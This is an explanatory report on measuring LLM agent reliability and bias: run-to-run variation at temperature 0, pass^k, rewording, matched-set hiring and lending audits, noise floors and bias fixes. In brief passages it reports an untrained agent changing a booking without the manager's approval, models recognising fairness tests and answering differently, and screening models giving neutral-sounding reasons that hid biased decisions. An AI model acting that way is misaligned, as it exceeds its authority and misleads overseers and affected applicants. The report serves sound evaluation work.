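A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score and then usually picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. The temperature setting controls how strong that preference is. At a temperature of 0, the model always takes the token with the highest score, so its output should be the same every time.

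In practice, a model's token scores can change slightly between runs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the total. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1000, because each 4 is lost in rounding, but 1000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1010. A model adds a huge number of values for each token. To save time, servers process several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add the values. If two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher.

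Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Patient, Different Order* with two small open models on their own computer. They sent the same request 20 times for each of 12 combinations of model, prompt and settings, at a temperature of 0. On an otherwise idle machine, all 20 answers were identical in every combination. With other requests running, four of the 12 combinations produced more than one answer. A company that uses a commercial model shares the model's servers with other customers, so it should expect some variation even at a temperature of 0. Fixing the random seed, which makes the software draw the same random numbers each time, doesn't solve the problem, because at best it repeats a single draw and the developer never sees what else the agent might do.

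Other sources of variation are more obvious. The reasoning models the Princeton team tested didn't let users set a temperature, so some of the variation in the models' results probably came from ordinary random sampling. Web pages also change between runs, as do the simulated customer's replies in ThinkingBox.

Small differences can also grow as an agent works. One changed word in a search can bring up a different document, which leads to a different next step. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) collected 1,140 runs from six models and found that 60% of splits between runs began in the first two steps. The tasks typically needed only two or three tool calls, so most splits had to come early. But Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed up to eight turns and still found that runs usually split at the first one.

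### What changes from run to run

In the Princeton study, outcome stability was low for all 15 models on both benchmarks. Agents were much more consistent in the types of action they chose than in the order they took them. Their use of computing resources varied a lot, especially on GAIA, and became less predictable in most models as tasks got harder. Many of the Claude and Gemini models took more actions on hard tasks.

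Rabanser and colleagues also found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of new models, but an overall score combining stability, robustness and the quality of stated confidence improved only slightly. The gains in this score were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make steady behaviour easier, while GAIA's open-ended tasks leave more ways to fail. A separate summary of the results, Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, warns that an agent can be reliable on one kind of task and struggle on the other, so a stability score from one benchmark may not apply to another.

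Yagubyan looked more closely at individual tool calls. Each model attempted each of 19 office tasks ten times, using simulated tools, such as email and calendars, that always gave the same reply to the same call. The agents called the tools in a fairly stable order, with an average similarity of 0.87. The details they passed to the tools, such as search terms and dates, were less stable, with an average of 0.69. The final messages were almost never identical.

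Part of the gap between 0.87 and 0.69 comes from how Yagubyan calculated the two scores. The comparison of details matches steps by their position in each run. If the agent makes an extra call at the start of one run, every later step is compared with the wrong step and can score 0, even if the agent passed the same details to the same tools. The comparison of tool order allows for extra calls, so they lower its score less.

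Agents succeeded more often on tasks where the tool order was stable, but stability in the details had no clear link with success. Yagubyan concludes that variation in the details is mostly harmless. This makes sense for the tasks in the study, where a search for "alice" finds the same person as a search for "Alice".

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested agents that read patient records and write orders for tests, drugs and referrals. Each agent attempted 50 tasks five times at each of two temperatures, for 1,000 runs in total. Llama-3.1-8B showed the clearest problems at a temperature of 0.7. It placed at least one order on 43 tasks, and its orders differed across the five runs on all 43. It placed an order in some runs and none in others on 26 of these tasks, and it changed the medical content of the order, such as the test, the drug or the dose, on 28.

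Pass-or-fail grades missed many of these differences. On 22 of the 43 tasks, the grade was the same in all five runs although the orders changed. The agent failed almost all of these tasks in every run, but in different ways. No agent in the study passed a task five times while changing the medical content of its order, so the results don't show that a successful agent would be unstable in this way. Both models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and compressed to run on an ordinary graphics card, so a leading model might do far better.

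The study also shows why the number of runs matters when testers count tasks that *ever* vary. If an agent has a 10% chance of leaving out an order on each run, it will do so at least once on 27% of tasks with three runs, 41% with five and 65% with ten. The same agent looks worse with every extra run. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also report *pairwise disagreement*, the share of pairs of runs in which the orders differ. Its expected value is the same for any number of runs, as long as there are at least two, so other researchers can compare their results with it. For Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 0.7, pairwise disagreement was 0.78.

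### Rewording the request

An agent that gives consistent results when a request is repeated exactly may not do so when the request is reworded. One customer might write "Book me a flight to NYC departing Friday morning", and another might write "I need to fly to New York City, leaving on Friday AM". An agent could handle the first wording correctly in every run but fail on the second every time.

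Sensitivity to wording differed widely between the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested, though the latest ones generally improved modestly. Their score is accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, which can hide changes on individual tasks. Suppose an agent solves tasks 1 to 8 of ten with the original wording and tasks 3 to 10 with the new wording. Its accuracy is 80% both times, so it gets a perfect 1.0, even though the result changed on four of the ten tasks.

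Some results change between runs even when the wording stays the same, so when counting the tasks whose results change with new wording, it helps to measure exact repeats as a baseline. If two runs with identical wording disagree on 10% of tasks and two runs with different wordings disagree on 18%, the wording accounts for about 8 percentage points. Without the baseline, a tester might attribute all 18 points to the wording.

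*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind test, combines rewording with repetition. It puts 544 text and image questions to 18 models. The questions are meant to be easy for people and come in families of four closely related versions. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. These are single questions rather than agent tasks, but they show how often leading models get easy questions wrong.

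The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they got all four answers right in only 85.8% of families. The best model reached 92.4%, and Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the share of families with at least one right answer exceeded the share with all four right by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Visual perception was involved in 73% of wrong answers.

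You can't tell from the family score whether a model is unstable or just has trouble with certain questions. A model that makes random mistakes on 3% of its answers will get all four questions right in 0.97⁴, or 89%, of families. A model that always misses the same 3% of questions, each in a different family, will get all four right in 88% of families. The scores are almost the same, but only the first model would change its answers if asked the same questions again.

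### What has made agents more stable

The simplest step is to lower the temperature. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced it from 0.7 to 0.05, pairwise disagreement fell from 0.78 to 0.33 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.29 to 0.08 for Qwen3-4B. But Llama-3.1-8B placed orders on only 21 tasks instead of 43, so the lower temperature changed its behavior as well as its consistency. Accuracy stayed low at both temperatures, with pass rates of 18% to 31%.

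Clearer requests may help too. In Yagubyan's study, the similarity across runs of the details passed to tools was 0.72 on well-specified tasks and 0.52 on deliberately vague ones, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". But the two groups contained different tasks, and no one tested whether rewriting the vague requests made the agents steadier. Some variation on vague tasks is also reasonable, since there are several good ways to prepare for a meeting.

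Kundu and Milletari report that 50 steps of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, raised the number of ThinkingBox tasks that Qwen3.8-27B passed in all 20 runs from 38 to 107. In the hotel booking task, the untrained model usually changed the booking without the manager's approval, but the trained model left the booking and its payments alone in all 20 runs.

Li and colleagues trained the model on 187 tasks that aren't in the benchmark. In each training step, the model attempted each task in a batch eight times, and the same kind of check that grades the benchmark gave each run a reward of 1 or 0. The training then made the choices from successful runs more likely and those from failed runs less likely. Li and colleagues had left out tasks that the model almost always passed or almost always failed before this training, so its results varied on the tasks that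 remained. This may be why the training improved stability so much.

Average success also rose, from 51.7% to 60.8%, so part of the gain in stability comes from better accuracy. But the trained model was also more stable than some models with similar averages. GPT-5.6-sol had a slightly higher pass@1 of 61.9% but passed all 20 runs on only 82 tasks. GPT-6 Astra, with a lower average, passed all 20 on 231 tasks, so there is still plenty of room for improvement. The model was both trained and tested in ThinkingBox, so it isn't clear how much of the gain would carry over to a different company's tools and policies.

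### Would better accuracy make stability irrelevant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept that an agent that never fails is perfectly stable, but point out that current agents are far from that level of accuracy.

It is possible to work out how close to perfect an agent would have to be. For a given pass@1, pass^k is lowest when every task has the same success rate and highest when all the failures fall on tasks that the agent never solves. With k = 20, the range is:

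| pass@1 | Lowest pass^20 | Highest pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.004% | 60% |
| 90% | 12% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99.9% |

You can infer almost nothing about an agent's repeat success from an accuracy of 60% or even 90%. At 99.9%, accuracy is enough to predict success across 20 runs closely, so measuring stability separately adds little. But a busy agent may handle the same kind of request 1,000 times a month. With a pass@1 of 99.9%, its chance of getting through the month without a failure could be anywhere from 37% to 99.9%. The best average on ThinkingBox is 66.5%, so stability will probably be worth measuring for some time for work like this.

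### When variety is useful

Stability isn't always desirable, as Rabanser and colleagues agree. They suggest that users ignore or give less weight to the measures that don't suit their work. Someone who asks for product name ideas doesn't want the same ten names every time, and an agent that tries different routes may get around an obstacle that would stop one with a fixed routine.

This is a good argument against requiring identical steps or wording, but a much weaker one against requiring stable outcomes. The product names can differ each time, but they all still need to be free of existing trademarks. A coding agent can fix a bug in several ways as long as the program works afterwards. In both cases, a tester can leave out the step scores and keep pass^k, with a grader that accepts any good answer.

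Variation between runs is also useful in training. The reinforcement learning that made Qwen3.8-27B steadier compared successful and failed runs of the same task. When all eight runs of a task had the same result, there was nothing to compare, so the researchers replaced the task.

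## Measuring whether an agent treats groups differently

Testers can look for bias in a language model by asking it about social groups and grading the answers. For example, they might ask whether a man or a woman is more likely to be good at maths, and mark down answers that rely on a stereotype. Leading models already did well on questions like this in early 2025, but a model that answers them fairly can still make unfair decisions.

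*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) describes both kinds of test on the same models. The models gave few biased answers to direct questions, but when they played characters from different groups, the actions they chose for those characters differed sharply. For example, most Asian characters stayed away from a protest, while most Black and Native American characters joined it.

A follow-up study, *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026), found 506 everyday decisions on which GPT-5.4's characters chose differently depending on their race, gender or politics, including what to order for lunch and how to care for a feverish child. The researchers searched for such differences and generated new scenarios when the first ones showed none, so the total doesn't show how common the problem is. Both studies measure how a model imagines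 people from a group, which may differ from how it would treat them as applicants or customers.

Reading an agent's reasoning doesn't reliably reveal bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), models screened job candidates and explained each choice. They gave neutral-sounding reasons even when their decisions clearly varied with race and gender. Any one of these explanations could pass for an honest judgement, so a tester has to compare decisions about candidates who differ only in race or gender to see the bias.

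### Building a matched set

Economists have used this kind of comparison on human employers for decades. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés and found that white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, are among the researchers who have adapted the method to language models. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, use it for hiring, lending and medical triage. The procedure has four steps:

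1. **Write a neutral case.** The AgentFairBench profiles are 40 to 75 words long. They leave out names, pronouns, ages, locations and any school or employer that hints at a group. Many are borderline cases, because a name is unlikely to change the decision on a candidate who is obviously strong or weak.
2. **Make copies that differ only in the name.** Together the copies form a *matched set*. AgentFairBench has six copies of each case, with names typical of white, Black and Hispanic men and women. It uses several names for each group, since any one name has associations of its own.
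3. **Run each copy several times.** Each run is separate, so the agent never sees two copies side by side. It also helps to mix the groups in random order. Otherwise, if the provider updates the model halfway through, the change could affect one group more than the others.
4. **Compare the decisions and scores within each set.** A strong candidate is strong in all six copies, so differences in quality between candidates cancel out.

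The analysis has to compare matched copies of the same application. In Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), rewording the instructions for a subset of cases seemed to lower Black candidates' ratings by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the Black and white names in that subset were on different applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

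### Four measures of the difference

The *flip rate* is the share of matched cases in which changing the cue changes the decision. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo 24,024 pairs of job candidates, each pair identical except for a name typical of Black or white Americans. In 953 pairs the model advanced only the candidate with the white name, and in 443 only the one with the Black name:

flip rate = (953 + 443) / 24,024 = 5.8%

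The *selection-rate gap* is the difference between the shares of each group that the agent selects. Pairs with the same decision cancel out, which leaves:

selection-rate gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

The flip rate measures how often changing the name changed the outcome, and the gap measures whether one group lost out overall. If the flips had favored each group equally often, the gap would have been zero at the same flip rate.

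The *impact ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a guideline in US employment law, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign of bias. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish these ratios every year. In one AgentFairBench test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet advanced 50.0% of candidates with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names:

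impact ratio = 0.500 / 0.646 = 0.77

That is just below the threshold. Each group had 24 candidates with two runs each, so the rates come from 24 and 31 successes out of 48. One more success for the white men would have raised the ratio to 25/31, or 0.81. The four-fifths rule does not account for small samples. The ratio also depends heavily on how selective the agent is. A gap of two percentage points gives a ratio of 0.96 if the rates are 48% and 50%, but 0.67 if they are 4% and 6%.

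The *score spread* is the highest score in a matched set minus the lowest, averaged over all the sets. If one candidate scores 72, 75, 70, 74, 71 and 76 under six names, the spread for that set is 6. Scores can differ even when the decisions are the same. For example, a lender's agent might approve both copies of an application but give one a higher interest rate.

### How much difference chance would produce

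Agents often give different results on identical requests, so some flips and spread will appear even if the name has no effect. The *noise floor* is the difference between groups that this run-to-run variation alone would produce.

The floor for a flip rate is how often two runs of the same copy give different decisions. If an agent answers yes with probability p, two runs differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues measured this floor in *Instability Floors* (2026) for a clinical agent that made five model calls for each of 16 invented patient cases. They ran every case ten times without changing anything, and the agent's decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. A flip rate of 9% between Black and white patients might therefore be pure noise. The floor ranged from 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for flagging caution over controlled drugs,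 so each type of decision needs its own floor.

Real bias adds surprisingly little to a flip rate. If the agent says yes to one copy with probability p₁ and to the other with probability p₂, then:

expected flip rate = average floor of the two copies + (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose an agent sends white patients to intensive care 50% of the time and otherwise identical Black patients 40% of the time. Two runs on the same patient would disagree at a rate of 0.50 for white patients and 0.48 for Black patients, so the average floor is 0.49. The bias adds the square of the gap between the groups, 0.10² or 0.01, which brings the flip rate to 0.50. A serious ten-point bias raises the flip rate by only one point, so a flip rate close to the floor is not evidence that an agent is fair.

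The direction of the flips is a much better guide to bias. If names had made no difference to GPT-3.5-turbo, about 698 of its 1,396 flips would have gone each way, give or take 37. The actual split, 953 to 443, is far outside that range. This comparison, known as McNemar's test, needs only one run per copy, but it can miss biases that cancel out, such as favouring women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs.

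### Why six groups look more biased than two

Score spreads need a different floor because the gap between the highest and lowest score tends to grow with the number of scores. If an agent's scores for the same candidate vary randomly, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, two runs will differ by 4.5 points on average. Six runs will have an average spread of 10.1 points, even if the candidate's name is the same in all six.

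Testers often measure noise by running the same case twice and taking the difference between the two scores. If they then compare the spread across six groups with that difference, a completely fair agent will seem to vary 2.25 times as much as noise can explain. Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an early draft. They took a ratio of about 2.4 as a sign of substantial bias, but almost all of it came from comparing the spread of six scores with the spread of two.

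The fix is to work out how much six scores would spread through noise alone:

- Use the repeated runs to measure how far scores stray from the average for the same copy.
- Draw six of these deviations at random, scaled to how noisy that particular case is, and take the highest minus the lowest.
- Repeat this many times for every case, and average the results to get the corrected floor.

Dividing the observed spread by this floor gives a ratio that should be close to 1 if the spread is only noise. When Claude Haiku made hiring decisions directly, its scores for identical candidates spread over 11.55 points out of 100. Noise alone would produce a spread of about 11.8 points, so the corrected ratio is 0.98. The faulty comparison would have given about 2.2. Across 40 AgentFairBench results, the faulty method put 32 above the noise floor, compared with 10 for the corrected method.

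If the noise roughly follows a bell curve, a tester can estimate the gap it would produce between the highest and lowest of six groups by multiplying the average difference between two runs by 2.25. The factor is 1.50 for three groups, 1.82 for four and 2.73 for ten. Noise also inflates flip rates that count every set in which any of the six decisions differs, since each extra copy adds another chance of a random change.

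### Testing for a consistent order

A small bias can be hard to see when an agent's scores are noisy. Suppose an agent takes one point off every candidate with a certain group's names, while its scores already vary by ten points. The bias will barely change the spread of scores, but that group will come last more often than it should, and with enough candidates its average score will be noticeably lower.

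The *within-set randomization test* looks for this pattern. The tester averages each group's scores over all the candidates and notes the gap between the highest and lowest group. A program then shuffles the six group labels at random within each candidate's set, recalculates the gap and repeats this, 10,000 times in AgentFairBench. The p-value is:

p = (1 + shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one) / (1 + total shuffles)

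If names don't affect the scores, the real labels are one more random arrangement, and the gap between groups should be typical of random arrangements. A very low p-value means few random arrangements produce a gap as large as the real one. The test doesn't assume the noise follows a bell curve. The program has to shuffle the labels within each set because a strong candidate's scores are high under any name.

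The average gap between groups works for this test, but the score spread doesn't. Shuffling the labels rearranges a candidate's six scores without changing the highest or lowest, so the spread stays the same and p is always 1.

Unlike the spread ratio, the randomization test also works when an agent's scores hardly vary between repeated runs. Llama 3.1 8B, run at a temperature of 0, gave the same score on 97% of repeated runs. In one hiring test its scores spread over just 1.23 points out of 100, but the noise floor was about 0.07, so the ratio was 17, with a 95% interval from 5 to 56. The ratio was this high because the model almost never changes its score, and it isn't evidence of enormous bias. In five other tests the repeated runs were identical, so the noise floor was zero and the ratio was undefined.

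A model that always gives the same input the same score can still react to particular names for reasons unrelated to race or gender, such as how common they are. Rerunning an identical input can't reveal this. Vohra and Ravikiran check for it by swapping names *within* a group. If replacing one white woman's name with another changes the scores as much as replacing it with a Black woman's name, there is little reason to attribute the change to race.

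### What AgentFairBench found

Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026 from four models: Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet, Claude Fable and Llama 3.1 8B. The cases were 24 job candidates, 12 loan applicants and 12 emergency patients. The models gave each case a yes-or-no decision and a score, such as a rating out of 100 for a job candidate or an interest-rate tier for a loan.

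The instructions came in five versions. One told the model to decide directly. Three others asked it to reason step by step, to simulate a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or to say whether it wanted more information. The fifth was a control about as long as the step-by-step version, but it didn't ask the model to reason. Haiku and Llama ran every version in every domain, while the main results for Sonnet and Fable cover only two versions in hiring. This gave 34 combinations of model, domain and instructions, each with its own tests.

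Most of the spread was no larger than noise would produce. In the 23 combinations with a usable ratio, the median was 0.88. The interesting results are the six below, where the two methods disagree. The p-values are adjusted for the 34 tests, since a few would be low by chance.

| Model | Domain and instructions | Spread ratio | Adjusted p | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | Hiring, decide directly | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.77 |
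| Llama 3.1 8B | Hiring, decide directly | 0.79 | 0.005 | 0.97 |
| Claude Fable | Hiring, simulated debate | 0.99 | 0.011 | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet | Hiring, simulated debate | 0.90 | 0.042 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hiring, reason first | 1.89 | 0.667 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Lending, may ask for more information | 2.40 | 1.000 | 0.86 |

In the first four rows, the groups ranked in a consistent order, although the spread was ordinary. Names typical of white men had the lowest average score in all four, between 1.4 and 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. In the last two rows, the spread was clearly wider than the noise floor, but no group did consistently better or worse. Llama's noise also varied a lot from case to case in those two tests, so their ratios are not very reliable. A tester who used only the spread ratio would have reported bias in the last two rows and missed it in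 the first four.

The small disadvantage for white men's names is the opposite of what Bertrand and Mullainathan found in human employers. It appeared in models from two companies, which makes it a little more convincing. One reason for caution is that Haiku gave its lowest scores to Black men's names in another hiring test, with a larger gap of 4.5 points, although that result narrowly missed significance.

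Morla and colleagues also split the job candidates in half and found that white men's names came last in both halves. They put the chance of this at 1 in 36, which would be right if someone had predicted beforehand that white men would come last. Without such a prediction, the chance that the same group comes last in both halves is 1 in 6.

None of the lending or triage tests showed a consistent order. The bias also did not grow steadily when the instructions asked for reasoning or debate, although the researchers had predicted it would.

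The cases were short, synthetic and chosen by the researchers, so the selection rates don't describe any real group of applicants. The setup was also much simpler than most agents, since every decision was a single model call. In the debate, one model wrote both sides, and when a model asked for more information, it didn't get any. Bias that builds up over several steps or comes from search results would not appear in the results.

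Each group had only five names, too few to separate the effect of a group from the effect of its particular names. Names also signal more than group membership. Two models judged people with the Hispanic names to be foreign-born in 70% and 100% of their ratings, so any result for that group could reflect assumptions about immigration. Human raters found the white men's names harder to pronounce than those of every other group but one. The researchers recommend at least 36 cases with three runs per copy to detect a moderate bias. This is affordable, since a full set of 1,080 runs on Haiku cost about $2.20.

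### Do larger and more realistic audits agree?

Vohra and Ravikiran reused the AgentFairBench profiles with 40 names and five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Across 40,726 requests, none of their 36 comparisons between white names and those of other groups was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. When the models rated job candidates, loan applicants and patients one at a time, Black names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale. This difference is in the same direction as the AgentFairBench result, but it is tiny.

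Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models recognize this kind of test. When asked to rank four identical candidates with different names, the models declared a tie every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. A tie under those conditions is weak evidence of how the models would treat real applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the test by using candidates of different quality, and balanced the names so that each group had equally good candidates overall. The models then almost never mentioned bias testing, and race still had no significant effect.

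Gao and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 14 models and more than 6,000 real job postings. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points and men's names by 1.9. Every model from 2024 onwards either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. Most of the newer models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or gender. Only one of the 14 models dates from before 2024, and the later ones don't follow a clear trend, so these results aren't enough to conclude that developers overcorrected and then fixed the problem.

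More realistic conditions can reveal much bigger gaps. Karvonen and Marks started with a simple screening task in which GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and other models showed little bias. They then added details from real employers, such as a description of company culture from Meta's careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates, even though the prompts included instructions not to be biased. An agent might therefore pass a simple test but show a large gap in use. Nobody has repeated this test on the newest models in the other audits, so the gap may since have shrunk.

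The audits so far mostly suggest that recent models slightly favor women and Black candidates or show no preference. But in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found that models favored men when estimating pay. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and had five models estimate a salary for each version. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 1.0% to 2.8%. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a recruiter, estimated $899 more for men on average.

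The versions differed in their descriptions of the candidates as well as in names. Men might be "decisive" and women "empathetic", for example, which could matter to an employer. To test whether these descriptions explained the gap, Keita and colleagues gave both versions of 300 résumés the same descriptions. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models they tested when the model played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of the four when it played a senior HR expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the original gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

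These studies differ in so many ways that it's hard to say why they find bias in different directions. The salary study tested mostly older models, including GPT-3.5, but it also tested GPT-4o-mini, which favoured Black candidates for callbacks in the study by Gao and colleagues. One model could favour a group at the interview stage and offer it less money later. An employer can't assume a published result applies to its own agent, so it needs to test the exact model and instructions it uses, and every output that affects people, including scores and salaries.

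### When several agents decide together

Testing each model separately isn't enough when several models make a decision together. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) had groups of three models predict either whether a person earned over $50,000 or whether they were a high credit risk. Each model received the others' answers and could revise its own for up to five rounds.

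This study used real records instead of matched sets, and measured bias as the difference in accuracy between men and women. This gap matters because a lender that misjudges one group more often will refuse more good customers from that group or approve more bad loans. But the gap doesn't prove that gender changed any decision, because one group's records may be easier to classify.

In one group of three models, the gaps were 10.8 to 11.5 points when each model worked alone, but 13.3 or 13.6 after discussion, depending on the format. In another group, the models' individual gaps of 9.5 to 10.9 points fell to 9.2 or 7.7 after discussion. Discussion usually reduced the gap slightly, with a median change of −3% for the income data and −8% for the credit data. But the results had a long tail, and on some measures the gap grew as much as tenfold. Madigan and colleagues conclude that testers can't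 predict a group's bias from the biases of its individual models.

The main point is sound, but the size of the tail is probably misleading. A gap that grows from 0.5 points to 5 counts as a tenfold increase, just like one that grows from 5 to 50. Dividing by a tiny starting gap has the same problem as dividing by a tiny noise floor. The income test also had only 488 people, so each accuracy gap has a standard error of 3 or 4 points. Using the same people throughout cancels some of that error, but a rise from 11 to 13 points could still be due to chance. A matched-set test of the whole group of agents, with repeated runs, would give a clearer answer.

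### Other details that shouldn't matter

The same method works for any detail that should be irrelevant. A tester can reorder the products on a page to see whether a shopping agent favours the first one, or change only an irrelevant number to see whether it affects a purchasing agent's decision.

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) varied the order of search results. They wrote questions about fictional people and places so that the models couldn't rely on memory. The first page of results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. The misleading document came first in half of the runs, and the correct one came first in the other half. The agent could make three tool calls before it had to answer, using each to search again or open a document.

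Putting the misleading document first made agents adopt the wrong answer more often in nine of the ten models, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. The tenth, Claude Fable 5, had too many missing responses to be sure. These effects are far larger than most of the racial and gender gaps in the hiring audits. Noise also distorts this difference less than it distorts a flip rate, because random errors are equally likely in either order and tend to cancel out.

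The researchers also recorded which documents each agent opened, which helps explain the errors. When the misleading result came first, Claude Opus 5 opened the correct document in only 58 of 200 runs. It never chose the wrong answer in those 58 runs but did so in 43% of the others, so it needs to read more before it answers. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened the correct document but still chose the wrong answer in 66% of those runs, which shows that it has trouble weighing what it reads.

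When Xiao and Yu put all the evidence in the prompt, order had no detectable effect in nine of the ten models. Testing the models alone would therefore have missed a problem that appeared when they had to search and choose what to read. The documents were about 17 words long and the agents had very few tool calls, so the effect may well be smaller in ordinary research.

Order affects other agents too. In the disguised rankings by Vohra and Ravikiran, candidates gained about a tenth of a place from being listed first, which is at least comparable to the largest effect of race. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that a product's position on the page affected shopping agents' choices, and that telling Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 to ignore position made no significant difference. In *AIM-Bench* (2025), agents managing a warehouse's stock relied too heavily on a demand figure when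 placing orders. The effect was strong in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 but absent in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These are older models, so anyone using a newer one should rerun the test.

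## Testing a bias fix and counting what it costs

A company whose agent treats groups differently can remove names from the input, edit or retrain the model, have several agents review each decision, or tell the agent to ignore race and gender. Any of these can shrink the measured gap between groups without making decisions fairer, so testing the fix takes as much care as finding the bias.

### Comparing before and after

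A tester should run the same matched sets before and after the fix. Each set contains copies of one case that differ only in a cue such as a name. The cases should also be new to whoever designed the fix. Someone who tries ten instructions on 50 résumés and keeps the best one may have picked an instruction that happens to suit those résumés.

Developers usually start fixing a bias because they have measured a large gap, and part of a large gap is often due to chance. A second test would therefore tend to show a smaller gap even if nothing had changed. Rerunning the old version alongside the new one shows how much of the drop comes from the fix.

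The main result is the change in the gap between groups, with a confidence interval. For each case, the tester averages repeated runs, then subtracts the difference between the groups after the fix from the difference before it. Suppose the gap falls from 6 points to 3 over 400 cases, and the per-case changes have a standard deviation of 0.40. The standard error is 0.40 / √400 = 0.02, or 2 points, so the 95% interval for the reduction runs from −1 to 7 points. Because this interval includes zero, the gap may not have changed at all.

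Checking whether the gap is significant before and after a fix is a poor way to test whether the fix changed it. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) told five models to ignore gender. Llama 3.3 70B had a significant gender gap with the instruction but not without it. However, the effect sizes were 0.13 with the instruction and 0.07 without it, and their intervals overlap heavily, so this is weak evidence that the instruction widened the gap.

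A bias fix can also change how many people the agent selects, how often it refuses to answer, how accurate it is and how much it costs. The tester should report all of these for the agent with and without the fix.

### Telling the agent to ignore race and gender

An instruction is the cheapest fix, since it adds only a few sentences to the prompt. Earlier studies had found that it worked in simple tests. Karvonen and Marks tried it in both simple and realistic ones, asking models to screen real résumés from IT workers. Every prompt included one of four instructions:

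- a reminder that discrimination is illegal
- a warning about legal consequences, which ruled out favouring disadvantaged groups as well as harming them
- a request to check for hidden assumptions
- several paragraphs on the principles of fair hiring.

The gaps were small with simple prompts, but adding a company's name, location and description of its culture raised Mistral Small 24B's gap from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates, averaged over the four instructions. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for brief reasoning first removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gap stayed about the same after the researchers deleted passages praising diversity from the company description, which came from Meta, so those passages don't seem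 to explain the direction of the bias.

Part of the increase may come from the models accepting fewer candidates. Mistral accepted 87% with the simple prompt and 40% with the realistic one. When a model accepts almost everyone, few candidates are close enough to the threshold for a slight preference to matter. If the model's ratings of candidates follow a bell curve, a preference that produces a 2-point gap at 87% acceptance would produce a gap of about 3.6 points at 40%. Mistral's gap was 11 points, so most of the increase must have another cause.

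Every prompt contained an instruction, so these results show that instructions didn't eliminate the gaps, but not whether the gaps would have been larger without them. Hoffstedde and colleagues made that comparison in the closest thing to a replication on newer models. They put 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format and gave each one 12 male and 12 female names. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each résumé for two jobs. The full study took 43,200 requests.

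Without an instruction, candidates with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale than those with men's names. Telling the models to disregard the name and not to infer gender from it lowered the gap by only 0.02 points. The 95% interval for this change runs from a fall of 0.07 to a rise of 0.02, so the instruction probably removed less than half of the gap. The researchers tested only one wording and ran each request once. They also didn't compare simple prompts with realistic ones, as Karvonen and Marks did, and no one seems to have repeated that comparison on the latest models.

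### Removing names and other cues

Removing names worked much better for Hoffstedde and colleagues. They used software to replace every name with a placeholder, and the advantage for women fell from 0.139 points to 0.004. The gap had to disappear because the men's and women's résumés differed only by name. This confirms that the names caused the gap, but it doesn't show what would happen with real résumés, which contain other clues to gender. The models also scored identical résumés differently 17% of the time, even at a temperature of 0, which gives a rough noise floor.

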